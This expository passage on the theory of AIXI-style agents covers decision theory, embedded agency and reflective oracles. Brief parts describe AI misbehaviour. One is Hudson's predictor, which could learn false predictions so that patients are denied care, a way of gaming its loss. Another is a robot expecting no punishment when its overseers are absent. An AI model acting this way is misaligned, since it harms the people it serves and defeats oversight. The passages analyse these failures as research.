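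This guarantee is weaker than optimality. If the mentor never presses B, Mentee may never learn what B does. Cohen and colleagues also warn that a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar. Mentee could then work out the series and carry it out. They describe a related agent, by Vanessa Kosoy, that takes an action in a given situation only if it has seen the mentor do so. That is safer, but it requires situations to recur exactly, which they rarely do in a complex world.

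The objection matters less in practice the more an agent can learn about an action without taking it. People know what would happen if they jumped off a cliff because they have dropped stones and seen things fall. A short hypothesis with one law for stones and bodies predicts that a person who jumped would fall too. A hypothesis that makes an exception for the agent's own first jump needs a longer program, so it starts with less weight. This is the best reason to expect a simplicity prior to predict untried actions well, although none of the convergence theorems guarantees that it will. Records of what other people did can also help, if the agent can separate the effects of their actions from their reasons for acting.

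The remaining cases are actions that can do irreversible harm and resemble nothing the agent has safely tried or watched. If the real world contains few of them, or if safe tests usually reveal the laws that govern them, a planner with a reasonable prior loses little by never trying them. If it contains many, the planner's choices about them depend on its prior, and a long record of correct predictions about other actions doesn't make those choices more reliable.

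## The objection that conditioning on actions misleads the planner

A planner can learn about actions it has never taken from records of what other people did, but the reasons people had for acting may also be related to the outcomes. Doctors may give a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients, so in hospital records, patients who got the drug may die more often than those who didn't, even if the drug saves lives. A planner that predicts such records perfectly could still choose the wrong treatment.

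### Actions as inputs and actions as evidence

Hutter's environments take the agent's actions as inputs, so only percepts change their weights. A joint model instead predicts the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence, so each of its hypotheses gives a probability for the agent's next action as well as for the percept that follows. A language model is a joint model because it predicts every word of a conversation, including its own replies.

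To plan with a joint model, the agent asks which percepts are likely given that it takes a certain action. The action then changes the weights before any percept arrives:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here h is the history, a is the action, λ is one of the joint hypotheses and ρ is their mixture. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one gives the action a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. After conditioning on the action, the first has nine times the weight of the second.

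*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that an action can change a joint model's prediction both through its effects within each hypothesis and as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Evidential decision theory counts both and recommends the action with the highest expected value given that it is taken. Causal decision theory counts only the effects, treating the action as an intervention, written do(a). Here that means updating the hypotheses' weights on percepts but not on actions.

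### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has treated some of its 200 patients and not others, with these results:

| | Treated | Recovered | Not treated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Mild cases | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All cases | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

Treatment helps in both groups. But if the hospital doesn't record severity, a planner sees only the bottom row. A perfect predictor of these records gives a 50% chance of recovery with treatment and 68% without, so a planner that conditions on its action treats nobody. If future patients have the same mix of severe and mild cases, 50% of them will recover without treatment, compared with 65% if everyone were treated.

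The figures of 50% and 65% for treatment are both averages over severity, with different weights:

- Given that a doctor chose treatment: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%
- If the planner treats everyone: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%

Using a model that takes actions as inputs doesn't solve this. An environment in which 50% of patients recover with treatment and 68% recover without it fits the records perfectly. Hutter's agent avoids the error when it learns from its own actions, because it chooses them using only the history it has seen, whereas the doctors also used information that isn't in the records.

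More records of the same kind wouldn't help either. One hypothesis is that doctors choose patients at random and the treatment does harm. Another is that severity affects both the doctors' choices and the recoveries. Both give every possible set of records the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The first is false but needs only three numbers (the share of patients treated and two recovery rates), while the second is true but needs seven, so a simplicity prior will probably favour the first. This could reverse if the records also included temperatures and doctors' notes that vary with severity, because a hypothesis with a hidden severity might then describe everything in fewer bits.

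The planner's own results may not correct its mistake. Suppose it leaves 900 new patients untreated, and half of them recover. The recorded recovery rate for untreated patients falls from 68% to 51.8%, still above the 50% for treated patients. If the planner instead treated a random half of its new patients, its results would soon show that 65% of the treated half recover, against 50% of the untreated half.

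### A universal prior over actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study "joint AIXI", a version of AIXI that applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, then plans by conditioning on its actions. They say that other researchers had usually assumed this would fail but hadn't proved it.

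Wyeth and Hutter's test case is an environment that copies the agent's output, giving a reward of 1 for a 1 and 0 for a 0. By dominance, the probability that AIXI's ordinary mixture gives to the correct percepts never falls below a fixed positive level. Wyeth and Hutter prove that under joint AIXI's model, this probability falls to zero for some series of actions. No computer could produce such a series, so they imagine an adversary choosing it. The failure is still surprising, because a person would notice the copying immediately.

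A small correction, normalization, removes the failure. Programs in Levin's class may stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalization divides each by their sum, so 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. With this change, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the adversary chooses. So in the copying environment, the unnormalized model loses probability to the possibility that the sequence ends, and eventually assigns almost none to the wrong percept. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

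The objection involves an adversary because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its own actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class. Reflective oracles are one way to remove this mismatch. Joint AIXI might never choose the series of actions that causes the failure. Nobody has proved that it does or doesn't learn to act well in ordinary environments.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that turns each joint hypothesis into an environment, then mixes the environments and updates their weights only on percepts. This mixture dominates both AIXI's and joint AIXI's, but dominance still guarantees nothing about untried actions.

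### Self-induced delusions

A joint model can also go wrong by treating its own past actions as evidence, an error that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call a self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's games correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model must then choose a box without the expert's knowledge, it picks one at random and predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

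Delusions can also survive contrary evidence. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best, so it starts by giving each a 0.2 probability of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

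| What the model counts as evidence | Probability that machine 3 is best |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 |
| Its own choice and the loss | 0.33 |
| The loss only | 0.08 |

An expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best as if it were not, and a loss on machine 3 would be a third as likely. A model that counts its own choice as evidence therefore doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best each time it plays that machine and loses. In three runs where Ortega and colleagues' model counted its choices this way, it settled on a wrong machine twice, and in one of those two runs it played that machine nineteen times out of twenty. In three runs where the model counted only the results, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end. Imitating the expert in this way is a form of Thompson sampling.

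Ortega and colleagues think that delusions may also affect language models. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that guesses "Maxwell" when it lacks the information to identify a research paper's author. The guess then becomes part of the text the model is continuing. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew the answer, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. A reader replying to the online post *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* finds this explanation of why language models make things up interesting, but thinks it needs more evidence.

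The problem is small when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For other cases, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and asking the expert at each step what they would have done. The model learns to predict the expert's answer and no longer treats its own action as evidence of what the expert knew. This requires an expert who can answer during training. Recordings of experts are not enough in general, even if they include every possible sequence of actions and results, because the hidden reasons for the actions still differ between recordings. A designer who has only recordings must add assumptions about those reasons.

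### Predicting the moves of a weaker player

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, predictor-policy incoherence, that can occur without hidden information. The model chooses its present action as if a less competent agent would choose the later ones. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, whatever comes next. A player who starts with a diamond and later chooses a heart always loses.

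Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. In a quarter of all games, the player starts with a heart and wins, and in an eighth, the player chooses three diamonds and wins. Two thirds of winning games therefore start with a heart. A model that plays by predicting a winner's moves starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But it would certainly win if it started with a diamond, because it would then choose diamonds in the other rounds too.

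Expectimax avoids this error because it takes the maximum over later actions too, so it finds the three diamonds. The error affects systems that sample actions from a prediction of success, or that look only one step ahead and rely on a prediction of their later behaviour.

Douglas and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the model on its own games. In the card game, each round of retraining on the winning games doubles the odds of starting with a diamond:

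| Player | Probability of starting with a diamond | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model trained on their games | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

They prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy in any task with a finite number of steps, states and actions and a win-or-lose result at the end. This requires the original policy to give every action some probability in every state. The hospital planner that never treats anyone fails this condition, so its own results don't correct it.

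They also tested retraining on two small games. In one, a padlock has fifteen switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five change and are known only to the experts in the training data. Retraining made the model much better at accounting for the possibility that it had failed, reducing a measure of its delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate only rose from 16.3% to 17.1%. In the other game, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when it went first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts 1 and a draw 1/2. The measured incoherence did not fall consistently, and the theorem only guarantees that it disappears in the limit. Douglas and colleagues have not tested the remedy on full-scale language models.

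### When forecasting the outcome helps

Even a planner that knows all the causes may get little help from a forecast of the outcome. Liu, Barocas and colleagues, in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2024), consider outcomes that depend on several yes-or-no factors. The planner can learn one yes-or-no fact about each person and then change one factor or do nothing. The paper proves that, if a good outcome is worth more than the resources an action uses, a perfect forecast of the outcome is the most useful fact only when the same action would produce a good outcome in every case.

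For example, suppose students return for their second year only if they have enough money and have learned calculus. Of 16 students, 3 lack only money, 3 lack only calculus, 1 lacks both and 9 lack neither. A perfect forecast identifies the 7 who will leave but not their reasons. Giving all 7 financial aid keeps 3 of them. If the college knows only which students lack money, it can keep the same 3 by giving aid to 4. If tutoring is cheap enough, it can also tutor the other 12, which keeps 3 more. Yet knowing who lacks money predicts who will leave less accurately than the forecast does, since it misses the 3 students who lack only calculus.

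Liu and colleagues extend this to planners that can learn several facts. With some exceptions, the most useful set of facts doesn't include the outcome forecast. This is an objection to reducing a world model to a single risk score and relying on that score to decide what to do, but not to AIXI, which makes a separate prediction for every action.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Its model correctly predicts that taking the five will bring $5, but falsely predicts that taking the ten will bring nothing. The agent therefore takes the five and never finds out that it was wrong about the ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of their own environment, calls this the five-and-ten problem.

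A dogmatic prior has the same effect, but it needs a large weight on a hypothesis that threatens the agent. A joint model can make the error even if nearly all its weight is on a hypothesis that says nothing about the ten. Suppose it has three hypotheses:

| Joint hypothesis | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the five and gets $5 | 98% |
| The agent takes the ten and gets $10 | 0.5% |
| The agent takes the ten and gets nothing | 1.5% |

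When the agent conditions on taking the ten, it has to discard the first hypothesis. The other two have weights in the ratio one to three, so the expected gain from the ten is $2.50 and the agent takes the five. A hypothesis that takes actions as inputs would have to make a prediction for both notes. The simple law "a note is worth its face value" covers both, so evidence for it from the five would also apply to the ten.

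Better self-knowledge can make the problem worse. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that if the mixture includes the true process that produces both actions and percepts, its predictions of the agent's own actions also converge to the truth. If the agent always takes the five, the probability that it takes the ten shrinks towards zero, and the prediction of what would follow from taking the ten depends on hypotheses with less and less total weight. If that probability reached zero, the prediction would be undefined, because Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. The paper rules this out by requiring every history to have nonzero probability, but that doesn't make the prediction correct. According to *Embedded Agency*, occasional random actions solve the problem in many cases. The difficult cases seem to be when something else in the environment behaves like the agent or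 predicts it.

Some training methods may even favour false predictions about untaken actions. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of intensive-care patients, 90% of whom die without extra care and 20% with it. The hospital chooses the option with the lower predicted mortality and scores the predictor by its log loss on that option. If the predictor gives the true figures, the hospital provides extra care and the expected loss is 0.72 bits. If it instead predicts more than 90% mortality with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and the expected loss falls to 0.47 bits, because the outcome is easier to predict. Solomonoff induction does not choose its predictions for their effects, but a system trained to minimise its loss might learn to. Hudson proposes scoring two predictors on the difference between their losses, so that neither gains from making the outcome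 more predictable.

### The evidentialist's reply

Evidential decision theorists reply that these errors come from conditioning on too little, and that an agent should condition on everything else it knows as well as its action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses the standard example, the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. An agent that looked only at the correlation would refuse to smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. But the agent can already feel the urge, the "tickle" that gives this defence its name. Once it takes the urge into account, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion.

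The same reasoning applies to the hospital. A planner that knows how severe a case is compares 40% with 20%, or 90% with 80%, and treats the patient either way. If it doesn't know the severity, it still knows that its choice can't depend on severity, whereas the doctors' choices did. In the reply to *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, the reader makes this argument about Ortega and colleagues' boxes, treating the delusion as a mismatch between the training data and the new situation. The solution is to keep the probabilities of the hidden facts and of the results, but drop the connection between the hidden facts and the choice. For the hospital, this gives 65% with treatment and 50% without, the same as an intervention would. The reader compares the error to staying away from the doctor because people who don't go are usually healthy.

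This is a good defence of evidential decision theory, but it doesn't help a planner whose records are incomplete. The calculation needs separate recovery rates for severe and mild cases, which those records don't contain. Ortega and colleagues likewise assume that the causal structure is known. A planner of either kind needs the same missing information, and can get it only from other data, its own experiments or its prior.

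According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, the defence can fail if the agent can't examine its own motives, or if it sees itself as one of a group of agents that decide in similar ways. It fails completely if the correlation is perfect. If everyone who smoked had the lesion, an evidential agent would refuse to smoke however well it knew its own motives.

Evidential decision theory also leaves open how much of a plan to condition on. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) finds two natural ways to extend it to a series of actions, but only one way to extend causal decision theory. An evidential agent can condition on each action as it comes or on its whole policy. Joint AIXI does the first, so its prediction for the next percept ignores the actions it intends to take later.

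Some researchers want actions to count as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts evidential planning partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions, and partly because it can help similar agents cooperate. If two copies of a program must decide separately whether to cooperate, each copy's choice is good evidence of the other's, even though neither choice affects the other.

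## The objection that the agent is part of the world it models

Two copies of a program that play against each other each have to predict something as complex as themselves. AIXI can't do this, because its hypotheses are the computable environments and AIXI itself is not computable. So none of its hypotheses contains another AIXI, or the machine that AIXI would be running on if somebody could build it.

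Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that this is a fault in the design, and that closer approximations of AIXI would inherit it. Their case, which led to long online exchanges in 2014, contains three claims:

- The true world is not among the agent's hypotheses.
- The agent mispredicts what happens when something damages or alters its own hardware.
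- The agent can't predict other agents as capable as itself.

A robot that works alone and never gets damaged could still have a false model of the world, so these claims need separate answers.

### The Cartesian boundary

In Hutter's framework, only actions and percepts pass between the agent and its environment. Critics call this separation the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's view that the mind is distinct from the body. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player affects the game only through the controller, nothing in the game can reach the player's brain, and the player can keep every possible version of the game in mind.

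A real robot is part of the world it models. Its processor heats the room, and people can open its case and change its program. Its memory can't hold a complete model of a world that includes that memory. Computable versions of AIXI can't fully model themselves either. AIXItl, for example, takes far longer per step than any program it considers, so it isn't one of those programs.

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI's guarantees depend on it being much larger than the world it learns about, whereas an agent inside the world is always smaller than that world. They don't object to a theory merely because it describes a machine that nobody can build.

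### Learning when every hypothesis is false

The bound on a mixture's excess loss doesn't depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that AIXI doesn't have to assume the world is computable to predict well. But the optimality results for its actions do assume realizability, and Demski and Garrabrant say nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without it.

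An agent with fewer hypotheses is worse off. If the data come from a stable source and one hypothesis has the lowest average log loss, Bayesian updating concentrates on that hypothesis, even if it is bad for planning. Suppose a robot's camera shows each day whether a neighbour's lamp is on and whether a bridge is icy. The lamp is on 90% of the time and the bridge is icy 10% of the time, independently. The robot has only two hypotheses, both wrong. It must decide whether to cross before it can see the ice. Crossing gains 1 if the bridge is dry and loses 20 if it is icy, and staying at home gains nothing.

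| | Lamp on | Bridge icy | Average log loss per day | Expected gain from crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 10% | 0.94 bits | −1.1 |
| Lamp hypothesis | 90% | 1% | 1.15 bits | +0.79 |
| Bridge hypothesis | 50% | 10% | 1.47 bits | −1.1 |

The lamp hypothesis loses about 0.32 bits less per day than the other hypothesis, so within a few hundred days the robot is almost certain of it. The robot then crosses every day and loses 1.1 a day on average. It would have stayed at home if it had kept the other hypothesis, which predicts worse overall. The prediction theorem holds throughout, and with equal prior weights the mixture's total prediction loss never exceeds that of the lamp hypothesis by more than one bit.

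This happens because log loss counts every bit equally, whether or not any decision depends on it. Most of the 66 million bits in a webcam frame are irrelevant to any plan. A universal mixture would avoid this problem, since "lamp 90%, ice 10%" has a short program. The risk is greatest when the accurate hypotheses are too long or too slow for the agent to consider, which is normal for an agent smaller than its world.

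Updating may also never converge on one hypothesis. Suppose the agent watches repeated tosses of a fair coin, and its only hypotheses are "60% heads" and "40% heads". Both have the same average log loss. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of about 100 heads or tails is common, and it makes the agent favour one hypothesis by about 4 × 10^17 to one. Yet the favoured hypothesis changes infinitely often. Most of the time, the agent is nearly certain of a false hypothesis. When that hypothesis is "60% heads", it would pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, although the ticket is worth only 50 cents on average.

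*Embedded Agency* lists further failures possible without realizability. For example, the agent's estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be badly wrong, and it may misidentify causes.

### The anvil

The best-known example of the claim about hardware is Yudkowsky's anvil problem. An AIXI that controls a robot body drops an anvil on its own computer to see what will happen. It predicts what the camera will show afterwards and plans what to do next, but it has no hypothesis in which it stops choosing actions.

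The predictions about the camera are the easier part to defend. Programs in Levin's class may stop printing, so AIXI can at least represent the end of its percepts, which amounts to a reward of 0 from then on. Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI*, a mock dialogue with a fictional defender, argues that AIXI would give such endings too little weight, because a program that stops needs an extra instruction. If that instruction takes 20 bits, "my percepts end when the anvil lands" has about a millionth of the prior weight of "my percepts go on as before".

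An anonymous AIXI specialist replied that the agent's model needs no special ending to represent the agent's destruction. The model can instead predict a black picture and the lowest reward for ever, and AIXI considers every computable possibility of that kind. The agent might still drop the anvil before learning that this is bad, as any learner might. The reply is stronger if the agent has seen other cameras go dark when crushed, because a simplicity prior disfavours an exception for the agent's own camera.

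But the agent's own survival is poor evidence of safety. Suppose it gives equal weight to "this routine is safe" and "each step of this routine carries a 1% risk of death". If it survives 500 steps, it will give the dangerous hypothesis less than 1% of the weight, even if that hypothesis is true, because an agent that died isn't there to update. The agent could still assign a high probability of death to actions it has never tried.

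Trainers could instead punish the robot whenever it lifts the anvil. *The Problem with AIXI* raises three problems with this. The robot would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which may not include every real danger. It might also notice that the punishments come from people pressing a button, and expect none when those people are away. And if it suspected that a large reward lay at the bottom of a cliff, small punishments near the edge might not stop it from jumping.

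### Damage to the part that chooses

A magnet is a clearer example than the anvil because the robot survives it. Suppose a robot has ten steps left. In each step it gets a reward of 1 for pressing the correct one of two buttons, and it knows which one is correct. It can first collect a bonus of 2 by walking past a strong magnet, but the magnet would damage its planning circuit, and the robot would press buttons at random from then on.

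The robot would get 2 + 10 × ½ = 7 by walking past the magnet and 10 by staying away. But expectimax assumes that the robot will choose the best action at every future step, so it values the walk at 2 + 10 = 12.

In the 2014 exchanges, the specialist also answered this kind of case, arguing that an event that changes what the agent's actions do is part of a computable environment. AIXI can represent the magnet as "after this point, the buttons respond at random", which gives the walk its correct value of 7. If this hypothesis has weight q, the walk is worth 12 − 5q, so the robot stays away when q is above 0.4.

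Another defender argued that an embodied approximation could learn nearly everything about its body from experience. It might see itself in a mirror, work out the physics of its camera and motors, and come to favour a program that simulates the whole robot, with an approximate model of the processor. He reasoned that if people can learn such facts and Solomonoff induction can't, human learning must be uncomputable. He later conceded that this argument has a limit. AIXI supplies each action from outside the simulation, so however accurate the simulation is, nothing that happens to the simulated processor affects the simulated choice.

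Soares argued that AIXItl might discover that the contents of its memory match its own calculations, but it wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting them, because it assumes it will go on acting like AIXItl. He also described a game in which another robot offers goods worth $100 in exchange for goods worth $1. The robot trades only if it can read, at fixed locations in its partner's memory, a short program that commits the partner to the deal. AIXItl controls its motors but not its own program, so it never gets the $100 goods, however long it trains.

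Critics of the game answered that people can't rewrite their brains on request either, and that Soares had in effect given the robot a badly designed output channel. Soares didn't dispute the comparison with people, but thought an ideal agent should be able to win. If the output channel could change the program, the robot might win, but after its first change it might no longer be AIXItl, and the theorems about AIXItl wouldn't apply to it. The game refutes the claim that an AIXItl with a body is the best agent within its limits. It's weaker evidence about ordinary tasks, where an agent's partners rarely insist on reading its memory.

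Cole Wyeth has since worked out a small change to AIXI that handles the magnet's interference. Ordinary AIXI treats its past actions as given. If a weak magnet once made it press the wrong button, its record shows only that it pressed that button and got nothing, which is the normal result of pressing it. Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions. It recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step and compares this with what it saw its arm do. It treats any mismatch as a fact about the world, so it can learn that magnets cause mismatches. Wyeth proves that, if the interference follows a computable rule, this agent does as well as an undamaged AIXI would in a world whose rules include the interference.

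Engineers could therefore teach the agent about its hardware by tampering with it harmlessly, and the agent could infer that an anvil dropped on it would interfere permanently. The proof covers an agent that can recalculate its choices exactly. But an approximation that later gets more computing power might treat its own earlier mistakes as interference, and Wyeth hasn't established what it would do in that case.

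### Predicting an equal

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of Matching Pennies to show why it is hard for an agent to predict another agent as powerful as itself. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each can read the other's code. If each could predict the other, the first would match and the second would differ, which is impossible. If each tries to predict the other by running its program, every simulation starts another one, and neither player ever finishes.

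Learning from experience doesn't remove the problem. By a well-known theorem, players in a repeated game who maximise expected reward come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own strategy, if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others really use. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because the best response to a set of strategies often lies outside the set.

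*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains a player's best response, whatever weights the player gives to the strategies in the set. In this game, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The set contains the strategies "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, then defect for ever", for every t. If tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added, the best response is no longer in the set. AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale, since its class contains every computable opponent but no other AIXI.

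### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer or choose at random.

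That freedom prevents a paradox. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle says yes, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below one half, the machine would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to say yes, making q equal to 1. If q were above one half, the oracle would always have to say no, making q equal to 0. Only q = ½ is consistent, because the machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer at random.

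Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that handles all such questions consistently. They also show how an agent can make decisions with it. Suppose action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15, which have utilities of 1 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability:

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

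The agent asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0. It never has to run its opponents' programs, so two agents of this kind don't get stuck simulating each other. In Matching Pennies, the only consistent answers make each player choose heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. The players are ordinary parts of each other's environments.

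Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a large class with a grain of truth. The class contains every computable policy and the policies that are optimal for the relevant mixtures over the class itself. A version of AIXI with these hypotheses can give positive weight to a world that contains other agents of its own kind. Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm builds it in stages, answering the first k questions to a precision of about 2^-k and checking the answers by running each machine for k steps. Wyeth and Hutter call this version of AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, partly because it has a better computability result than AIXI itself.

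Even with a grain of truth, a Bayes-optimal agent may still explore too little to learn to act optimally when both the environment and its opponents are unknown. Leike and colleagues prove that players who all use Thompson sampling come close to a Nash equilibrium. That may still be a poor outcome, since permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The theory also assumes that all players consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is a Nash equilibrium, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. A driver who relies on a "left" oracle will crash into one who relies on a "right" oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the shared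 oracle as hard to justify. It also shows that every probability distribution is computable given some reflective oracle. The choice of oracle can therefore build in prior knowledge, much as the choice of universal machine can.

The repair also does not address the size problem. An agent with a reflective oracle has unlimited time and knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the repair's most serious limitation, and say it leaves unclear how such an agent would approach improving itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in making the agent part of the world. In their model, the agent is just a collection of bits inside the universe's computation. Wyeth and Hutter think that model makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

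### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, combines reflective oracles with self-prediction. Its agents use joint models, in which each hypothesis describes a whole universe containing both the agent and its surroundings. An agent's beliefs about itself and about the world can therefore depend on each other, unlike in Self-AIXI.

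A simplicity prior favors universes in which agents share a policy. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe with two unrelated policies of that length needs 2,000 bits for them, while a universe with two copies of one policy needs 1,000 bits and a short instruction to copy it, so the prior gives the second far more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. They see this as a reason for an agent to expect similar agents to behave similarly.

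Here a grain of truth means that the hypotheses include the real universe, with the agent in it. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class of hypotheses that meets this condition and includes all computable universes. The agents' behaviour then comes close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and how it resembles the others.

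This shows that agents can predict each other without infinite regress, and that two copies can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't show that the agents do well. An agent's policy can be best according to its beliefs even if the agent has false beliefs about the actions it never takes, as with the agent that always took the five-dollar note.

### Limited reasoning and partial hypotheses

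Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, addresses the assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A real agent might know the laws of physics exactly and still be unable to calculate whether a bridge will hold. Bayesian updating on each new proof doesn't solve this problem. *Embedded Agency* explains that no computable prior is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so every such prior is false, and its probabilities can swing wildly as proofs come in. A logical inductor instead treats probabilities as prices in a market. It requires only that no trader with a quick method of calculation can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking a limited amount. Long before it could calculate a distant digit of pi, it should give that digit about a one in ten chance of being 7. The method is computable but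 extremely slow, and its guarantees hold in the long run. It covers belief and doesn't by itself provide a way to plan.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, addresses worlds too complex for any hypothesis to describe fully. A hypothesis here is a set of probability distributions, which can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case within the set. In the bridge example, the robot could consider the hypothesis "the bridge is icy 10% of the time, and the lamp may do anything". This hypothesis is true, doesn't lose weight for failing to predict the lamp, and leads the robot to stay at home. The agent then needs only a true partial description, a much weaker requirement than realizability. But planning for the worst case makes the agent cautious, and it can give up good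 opportunities when a hypothesis leaves too much open.

### Whether the errors are rare

Hutter has long argued that AIXI would not destroy itself, since people believed in immaterial souls for thousands of years and mostly got along fine. But pain also protects people, and those born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. Evolution seems to have provided this protection without people needing a correct theory of the body. A designer could build similar protection into a robot, and Wyeth, who thinks critics have overstated AIXI's philosophical problems, expects small changes of this sort to be enough in practice. Demski and Garrabrant disagree, holding that embedded agents face several problems "different in kind" from approximate Bayesian updating, so better approximations of AIXI would not solve them.

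The defenders have the better case on hardware damage. A robot can learn about damage from other machines, early-warning sensors and harmless tampering, and it rarely has to understand how its planner works to protect it from an anvil. Upgrades are harder, because a planner can't easily work out what a more capable version of itself would do.

How often an agent must predict something as complex as itself depends on its environment. A warehouse robot may never need to, while a trading program may do so all day. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AI agents built from the same model resemble one another from the start. An agent can often manage with a rough statistical model of its rivals, as people do, but AIXI's theorems don't establish how well that works.

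The true world is missing from the hypotheses of every agent smaller than its environment. Such an agent can still plan, as people do every day with false models, but good predictions on average are weak evidence that its plans are good. The robot at the bridge needed an accurate forecast of the ice, and its overall log loss gave almost no indication of whether it had one.

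## Whether a model of sense data is a model of the outcomes wanted

The robot at the bridge had to stay off the ice, but its hypotheses gain or lose weight only by how well they predict what its camera shows. A dry bridge and a photograph of a dry bridge taped over the lens produce the same picture. This isn't a problem for AIXI's goal, which is to maximise the rewards it receives, because those rewards are part of its percepts. People who build a planner usually want something in the world, such as a safe crossing or a cured patient, and a reward is only evidence that they have got it.

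### Altering the sensors

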